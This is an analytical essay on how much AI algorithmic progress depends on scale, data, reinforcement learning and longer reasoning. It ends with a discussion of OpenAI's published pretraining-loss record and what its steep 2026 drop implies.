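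Their explanation is that components work best with others of their own generation. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing it with a modern engine in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Developers can avoid this mistake by adding each accepted change to the baseline before they test the next, as Microsoft does.

The factor of 1.33 is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The same method lowers the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM to 5.9, further below the prediction. The gains probably overlap, but by an uncertain amount.

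Whichever method is right, the total gain at this scale is small compared with the best-known estimate of progress between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 22,000. Multiplying 7.9 by the factors that Gundlach and colleagues take from other research (2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers) gives about 76.

### How the Transformer's lead grows

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only in larger runs, so they trained eight sizes of LSTM, retro Transformer and modern Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries what it has read forward in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The Transformers they trained had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11 million. They tuned the learning rates of all three with equal effort and fitted a power law to the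 reducible loss of the best runs.

| Model | Scaling exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

Most of the change in slope therefore came with the original Transformer, and the later components mainly shifted the curve sideways. Changing the optimizer also had little effect on the slope, and Gundlach and colleagues cite research that found the same for Muon.

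On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 from switching to the original kind of Transformer. That is a little above the earlier estimates the paper cites, which are 60 and, for runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, 20 to 50.

Extending the same exponents to 2023, when the largest runs in their analysis used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the retro Transformer a gain over the LSTM of about 1,300. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the gain is 7.9/1.33, or about 5.9. It grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33, so it slightly more than doubles with each of the roughly seven tenfold increases in between.

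### Rebuilding the total

The 1,300-fold gain applies to a Transformer whose training compute is split correctly between model size and amount of text. Developers followed Kaplan's split until 2022, so Gundlach and colleagues count the correction as a separate invention.

| Change | Gain at the compute of 2023 | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
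| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts models and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total. The third row combines a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models with the 1.33 for newer components.

The reconstructed total works out to a gain of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. It is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements that the study didn't cover. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which the revision roughly halved.

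Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to show how much of this progress needed larger training runs. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have raised it only 155-fold, doubling it every 13 months. Even this slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

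### Growth without new inventions

Efficiency measured against an LSTM can keep rising even after invention stops. A developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year seems to gain 63 percent a year. That figure combines the growth in compute for the largest runs, about 4.2-fold a year, with the difference in slope between the two architectures' scaling curves. On a logarithmic scale, it is almost half of a threefold yearly gain.

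*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this mostly explains the well-known threefold rate, because the estimate counted it as new progress when the same old inventions produced larger gains in larger runs. A commenter on that article replied that the data include models from different years with similar compute, so the regression should have found no progress if the later models were no better.

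The close link between compute and release date in the data weakens that reply. The researcher behind the threefold estimate, writing for Epoch AI, largely accepts that scale dependence contributed and says that statistical estimates tend to assume there is none. The threefold rate may therefore describe what developers gained as their training runs grew, rather than what new inventions would have achieved at constant compute.

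### How far the extrapolation can go

The study's main weakness is that it draws conclusions about much larger scales than it tested. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and calls it heroic to extend the results by five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold gain at a loss of 4.4 is partly an extrapolation. The Transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach that loss, so the LSTM would need almost 10¹⁸, which is more than any of the LSTM runs used.

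Over such a long extrapolation, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.074 instead of 0.067, the total would fall from 3,360 to under 500. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity tests gave totals from 485 to 35,860, and a wider test gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The total's agreement with the older estimate, to within a factor of 6.5, is therefore weak evidence for either number.

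The LSTM may also have had bad settings. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale. A more basic problem is that few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, while many have spent years on Transformers.

Other experiments give mixed support for the idea of a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between architectures in how loss falls with more data. Their own models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which may have hidden part of the Transformer's advantage with long texts. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but the factor of 352 is only a rough guess.

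The study could also have missed other gains that depend on scale. It treats the advantage of mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of about 2. Forethought cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain rises with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly concludes that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale.

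Critics of "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)" objected that it relied on tests of about six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. Their examples include Muon, compressed attention and DeepSeek's method of balancing experts. A researcher on the Gundlach study replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to 2023 and that these later inventions matter. The article's guess is that everything since the Transformer has improved the core learning method by less than a factor of 10, including an allowance for untested innovations. This estimate excludes better data, software tuned to particular chips, and methods that handle long texts.

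### The case for better data

The Gundlach study includes no experiments on data, because it measures loss on a fixed kind of text, and better data can raise benchmark scores without lowering that loss. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) illustrates this with two models. Llama 2 (2023) would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts and the history of internet spam better than the newer Qwen3 would. Nobody tests for that knowledge, and Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic text in mathematics, code and other subjects that benchmarks cover.

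Epoch AI thinks data explains a large part of recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough for that. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than inventions that need larger runs.

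*DataComp-LM* (2024) isolates the effect of data by keeping the training recipe fixed while researchers change the text. It started with 416 experiments that varied the training set and the amount of compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on its best public dataset scored 64 percent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much training compute.

The models were almost the same size, so nearly all of Llama's extra compute went into more text, where returns were already diminishing. The 6.6 figure therefore can't be read as the gain from better data. As Gundlach and colleagues read the experiments, a tenfold gain is claimed for the best dataset, but most common web collections are within a factor of 3 of one another.

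Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) directly compares progress in model recipes with progress in data. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while UltraFineWeb is much larger and more carefully filtered. The researchers scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

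| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The first two gains multiply to 44, but making both changes gave only about 15, which suggests that these gains in compute can't simply be multiplied. With the 2025 text in place, the newer model recipe added only about 25 percent. The researchers still call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores at one level of compute.

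The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions are mostly in ordinary English. GPT-NeoX, a newer model recipe, scored below GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP even though it had a lower loss on a held-out text collection.

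Dwarkesh Podcast's researchers warn that the balance between gains from data and gains from the model may change in larger runs. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, but large ones can handle it and benefit from the greater quantity. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to the model help more in large runs, because they keep those runs stable or let them fit into memory, and so add little to a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

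So there is good evidence that data contributed the larger share of the gains for small models on general-knowledge benchmarks, but not for the largest runs. The experiment also mainly compared different selections from one finite stock of web pages. It left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts, both of which developers now use heavily.

Comparisons between finished models rarely show which inventions produced the gains. One commenter on "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)" pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag score of two model families from 2023 while using about a tenth of their compute. Gopher did this despite following Kaplan's inefficient split between model size and data. The article's author suggested that the data explained the result, since Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind might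 equally have had better settings or unpublished methods.

The article gives its own breakdown of the gains for nanochat, a public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The author suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from better use of the chips. These factors multiply to 600, but the last three are guesses, and many other combinations would also fit.

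### What a speedrun can show

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems by fixing both the hardware and the target. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can. They started from the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.6-fold a year.

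It would be wrong to conclude that the field's training recipes improved that fast. Many early records applied methods that were already in use elsewhere. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 |

METR also judged how original each idea was. Ideas it considered shallow or moderate produced about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. One record, for example, came from switching to a newly released software library for attention, which made training about 30 percent faster. These labels are judgments, but others can check them against the public code for every record.

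The contest measures time, so its speedups reflect both fewer operations and faster ones. METR cites an analysis that found a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware between the original GPT-2 of 2019 and the speedrun. Two analyses estimate that the number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. The rest of the speedup must come from completing more operations per second, for example with lower-precision arithmetic.

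Developers of large models can't count on the same increase in speed. Training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' maximum speed, with no strong upward trend, according to figures in the discussion of "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)". Much of the engineering at that scale goes into offsetting the delays of larger clusters.

The speedrun is nevertheless good evidence that its improvements work together. Each record can build on code that already contains the earlier improvements, so nobody has to multiply gains measured separately. The speedrun has also produced at least one important invention, Muon, which appeared in the third record and which developers later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

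Muon's success doesn't show that other records would help large models. One record, set with the help of an AI agent called Station, involved discovering that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Fixing such a fault can speed up this program without affecting any others. The list of records also omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much work each improvement took.

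AI agents had contributed to four speedrun records by April 2026, and METR considered none of them deep. It didn't conclude that agents have worse ideas than people, because recent human records looked similar and four cases are too few. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR counted five such records by August but could not tell whether progress in the speedrun had accelerated.

A fixed small target also can't show how a gain changes with scale. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the original Transformer is about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Contestants working at that scale would have found the Transformer, but they would not have learned that its advantage might grow to a factor of hundreds.

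## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as other routes

Since 2024, developers have made models much more capable without needing better base models. They train the model further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and they let it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both methods use compute, but neither changes the pretraining loss, which developers measure on the base model before any further training.

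### Learning from checked answers

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a typical setup with about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, using up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per solution. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

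The program then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward. If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then repeats the process with the updated model.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 85 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance, it will fail all 16 only 19 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works better when the base model is already good enough to find a solution occasionally.

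This also explains how capability can rise while the pretraining loss stays the same. A base model may solve a problem only one time in twenty. Further training can make it succeed most of the time without improving its predictions of ordinary text. According to Epoch AI, reasoning training usually combines reinforcement learning with training on example solutions, in several stages.

### What longer reasoning adds

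A model that has to answer "What is 47 × 86?" immediately must do the whole calculation while producing the first few digits. If it can write out steps first, it can work out that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

Writing out its reasoning also gives the model a chance to find its own mistakes. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right 36 percent of the time. If it notices and corrects half of its errors, that rises to 60 percent.

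Longer reasoning uses inference compute, which grows with the number of tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations for a 200-token answer and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Unlike the cost of training, which the developer pays once, the cost of reasoning recurs every time the model answers a question.

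Reinforcement learning needs inference compute too, because the model has to write the solutions it learns from. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, a single problem can take almost 200,000 tokens in one round of training.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models give the clearest example of higher capability at the same loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the models' published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jared Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

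| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so a Claude model's loss can't be compared with a GPT model's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

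o1 and o3 score higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on the public index as well as on Anthropic's version. Epoch AI's public scores are 128.8 for GPT-4o, 137.6 for GPT-4.5, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. But the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 use both far more than GPT-4o does.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for capability but no maximum. This matters for proposals to limit AI development by pretraining loss, because such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

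### The equivalent in pretraining compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training raised benchmark scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. It fitted benchmark scores against training compute for models without reasoning training, then calculated how much more compute one of them would need to match a reasoning model.

DeepSeek's models allow a rough check, because DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model, on the same base model as V3. On Epoch AI's public index, R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with compute. If the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is used to convert their scale to the public one, their estimate implies that ten times the compute adds about 9 points. The 6.6-point difference between R1 and V3 then matches the gain from about 6 times the compute, or between 4 and 11 times across the three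 model families they studied.

This gain required little training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent as much as pretraining.

For o3 and GPT-4o, the same conversion gives a factor of about 120, with a range from roughly 50 to 800. That range is too wide for a precise estimate, but it suggests that a tenfold gain describes the first reasoning models better than later ones. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The gain may be much smaller for tasks without clear answers.

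Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the public index, though it probably used less total training compute.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues found that the results of reinforcement learning also follow a predictable curve. Their formula is

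R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. When C is much larger than M, the distance from the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B). The ceiling then plays the part of the loss floor, and B that of the scaling exponent.

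As with pretraining, a better recipe can either save compute or raise the ceiling on the model's performance. The table shows three invented recipes that all start at 20 percent with B = 1. The original has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches half its gain after 2,000 chip-hours. The faster one reaches half its gain after only 1,000 chip-hours. The last one takes 4,000 chip-hours to reach half its gain but has a ceiling of 70 percent.

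| Chip-hours | Original recipe | Faster recipe | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 33% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 47% | 37% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 56% | 53% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 59% | 64% |
| 128,000 | 59% | 60% | 68% |

A developer who stopped after 2,000 hours would reject the recipe that does best in the end. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. For example, allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling.

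The experiments used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Most changes to the recipe affected how fast the model approached its ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling itself. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. But without this change, the finished recipe did almost as well on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the benefits of different changes overlap here too.

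In their main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours correctly predicted the curve up to 45,000. These forecasts were good, but they extended the curve by a factor of only two or three, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of about ten thousand. The formula also applies to only one model trained on one set of problems, and the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

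*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler formula that several later papers use,

R = R₀ + b × ln(C/C₀),

where R₀ is now the score at a reference amount of compute C₀, and b sets how fast the score rises. This is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and it approximates the middle of the S-curve. Both formulas fitted the measured scores very well. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but varied more for programming and planning.

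The straight line has no ceiling, so it can be badly wrong when extrapolated to much more compute. For the original recipe in the table, a line that matches the curve at 2,000 hours rises by 23 points with every tenfold increase in compute. It predicts a score of 82 percent at 128,000 hours, where the curve gives 59 percent.

### Whether the gain can happen only once

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are an expensive substitute for progress in pretraining. In Ord's account, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model, while companies turned to these other methods. Both could grow quickly at first because they started out using little compute. Once they account for a large part of a company's compute, further growth becomes expensive and much of the improvement may stop.

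Given R1-Zero's figure of 3.75 percent, ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised its total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about 3.5, and the one after that by about 8. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Developers can make only one or two such jumps before another takes almost as much compute as scaling up all of training tenfold.

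Inference compute has a different limit, because a capability that costs more than hiring a person has little economic value. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that such scaling probably doesn't explain most recent gains. A reader's comment on the article proposes testing this by comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete.

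Suppose a model does an hour's work for $5, while a person charges $100. After the time horizon has doubled three times, the model can do an eight-hour task that would cost $800 in wages. If its cost per task has also doubled three times, to $40, the model still costs 5 percent as much as the person. But if its cost has quadrupled with each doubling of the time horizon, it charges $320, or 40 percent. After two more doublings at that rate, the model would cost more than the person.

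The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen rapidly, even counting the extra tokens that reasoning models write, which supports Redwood's side. DeepSeek's 2026 models also support it. On Epoch AI's public index, the July version of V4 Flash scored 154.4, compared with 149.2 for the April version of V4 Pro. Flash has about a quarter as many active parameters, so it used less inference compute per answer unless it wrote nearly four times as many tokens. A capability that first requires very long reasoning or a large model can therefore become affordable soon afterwards. This doesn't show that the newest capabilities are affordable when they first appear.

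Ord is probably right that the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute can't last, but the gains could continue after it ends. A better recipe or base model can raise the performance ceiling or reach it with less compute. Khatri and colleagues' larger model outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The gain from a one-time expansion of compute would be the last only if recipes and base models also stopped improving.

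### The faster trend since 2024

If reasoning was a new source of progress, capability should have started to rise faster when developers adopted it. Epoch AI's public index fits that prediction. Its best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, starting in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among other models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up by about 90 percent, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Both the date and the size of the change are imprecise because so few models set records.

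In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight possible shapes for the trend by fitting each to earlier models and predicting later ones. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, and the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. The speedup may be smaller on tasks that are harder to check automatically.

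The trend for the field as a whole hides differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that the speedup of 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's own speedup came only in late 2025, and each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Epoch AI's public scores support this:

| Company and models | Period | Points per year |
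|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 |
| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2024 to July 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2023 to September 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

These rates use only the first and last model in each period. Given the uncertainty in the scores, the last rate could be from about 16 to 30.

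nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup came from moving to large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done earlier, rather than from AI agents helping with research, as some people believe. That would explain why progress in OpenAI's main models didn't speed up again. They gained 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents were speeding up research throughout the field, OpenAI should have benefited too. However, its Pro models, which use more compute per answer, gained 11 points in the six and a half months to April 2026, so the result depends partly on which models one compares.

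The timing of Anthropic's progress also only partly fits this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a long reasoning mode, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than the version from four months before. Progress then slowed to about 9 points a year until Sonnet 4.5. The later speedup could still reflect much heavier use of reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has not published the compute figures that would show this. By 2026 pretraining loss was also falling faster, so reasoning can't account for all of that year's gains.

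### More terms in the formula

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning do not change the law for pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 was a larger model than GPT-4o and had a lower loss, as the law predicts. But pretraining loss is no longer enough to predict which of two finished models will be more capable. A formula for capability must now also include terms for the compute and recipe used in reinforcement learning, and for the inference compute used on each answer.

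These terms can't be added up, because each route affects the returns from the others. A larger base model increases how much reinforcement learning can achieve, and so does allowing longer reasoning during training. Pachocki goes further and describes the other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. The evidence supports the weaker claim that pretraining affects how far the other methods can go. o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o with a base model of nearly the same quality, so developers can also add a lot of capability without a much better base model.

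Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data together. Until such a law is found, a developer can forecast a base model's loss over several orders of magnitude of compute, but can forecast the results of reinforcement learning over only a factor of two or three.

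## What the laboratories' own loss records show

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their best models, so outsiders have had to estimate progress from benchmark scores and open models. OpenAI published a record of its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years, then fell steeply in 2026. Better algorithms could explain that, but the record doesn't include each model's compute, and other explanations fit it at least as well.

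### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of its training data. Pachocki published the results to support a proposal for shared safety standards based on loss. He decided that the proposal mattered more than the risk of giving competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

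The table gives some of the losses. Those for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
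| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model with the mathematics results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, plotted the losses of 13 models against their dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the slower rate and just under one at the faster rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between about 4 and 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

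The slower rate averages over a very uneven period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by 0.006 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had losses close to each other. The first part of the fall after GPT-5.2 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had reached in early 2025 with GPT-4.5.

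The dates are also a poor guide to when the progress happened, because they show when OpenAI released or evaluated a model, not when it trained the base model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, so they probably share a base model or use closely related ones. Counting each of these releases as a separate point flattens the line for those years, even if OpenAI was making progress on models it had not yet released.

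### What a fixed curve predicts

A straight line on this chart is not what a scaling law predicts, even if a developer's compute grows steadily. Suppose compute grows by a factor c every year and the recipe stays the same. After t years the loss is

L = E + R × c^(−αt),

where E is the loss floor, R the reducible loss at the start and α the scaling exponent. The reducible loss shrinks by the same *percentage* each year. The absolute fall gets smaller, because it is a fixed percentage of a shrinking amount.

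Suppose the loss starts at 0.91 with a floor of 0.5, and compute grows fourfold a year. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 19 percent a year, so the loss falls by 0.079 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third. If recipes also become three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and that part shrinks by 32 percent a year, but each fall is still smaller than the one before.

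A sevenfold speedup therefore means that effective compute began to grow much faster, that the new models follow a steeper curve or one with a lower floor, or that the test began to favor the newer models.

### How much compute the fall is worth

OpenAI's chart has only dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute there instead. That would largely show why the loss fell. If all the models lay on one curve, growth in compute would explain the fall, but if the 2026 models lay well below the curve of the older ones, better training recipes would explain it.

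Outsiders can still convert the fall in loss into effective compute, if they are willing to assume an exponent and a floor. Going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 on a fixed curve takes

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/α)

times as much effective compute. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.154, that is (0.41/0.26)^6.5, or about 19. A similar calculation converts METR's two rates into yearly growth in effective compute. On a fixed curve, the loss falls at a rate of α × ln g × (L − E) a year, where g is the yearly growth factor. The table assumes that the loss was 0.90 at the break.

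| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Yearly growth just before the break | Yearly growth just after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 1.4 times | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 73 times | 1.6 times | 29 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor or exponent for its code. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which would require a floor below 0.68. If the floor were exactly 0.68, the fall in loss would be equivalent to using about 950 times the compute. The chart is therefore consistent with either a modest or an enormous gain.

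The conversion also suggests that the flat years are at least as unusual as the steep fall. If compute grows fourfold a year and recipes improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, close to the table's figure of 13 for the period just after the break. Before the break, it grew by less than a factor of 2 under any of the three assumptions. A total gain of 19 times over the three and a half years after GPT-4 is only about 2.3 times a year, and even 73 times is only 3.4 times a year, including both the growth in compute and better recipes. Unless the floor is much higher than 0.6 or the exponent much smaller than 0.154, OpenAI's base models have improved more slowly since GPT-4 than the usual trends would suggest, despite the acceleration.

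### Explanations for the steep fall

Better recipes could produce a drop of this size. Magic's comparison with DeepSeek suggests that two recipes in use in the same year can differ in efficiency by a factor of ten or more. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. But OpenAI has not published the recipes behind its 2026 models, so there is no direct evidence of how much they contributed to the drop. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is possible, but not before 2027, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard the 2026 drop as the result of such advances.

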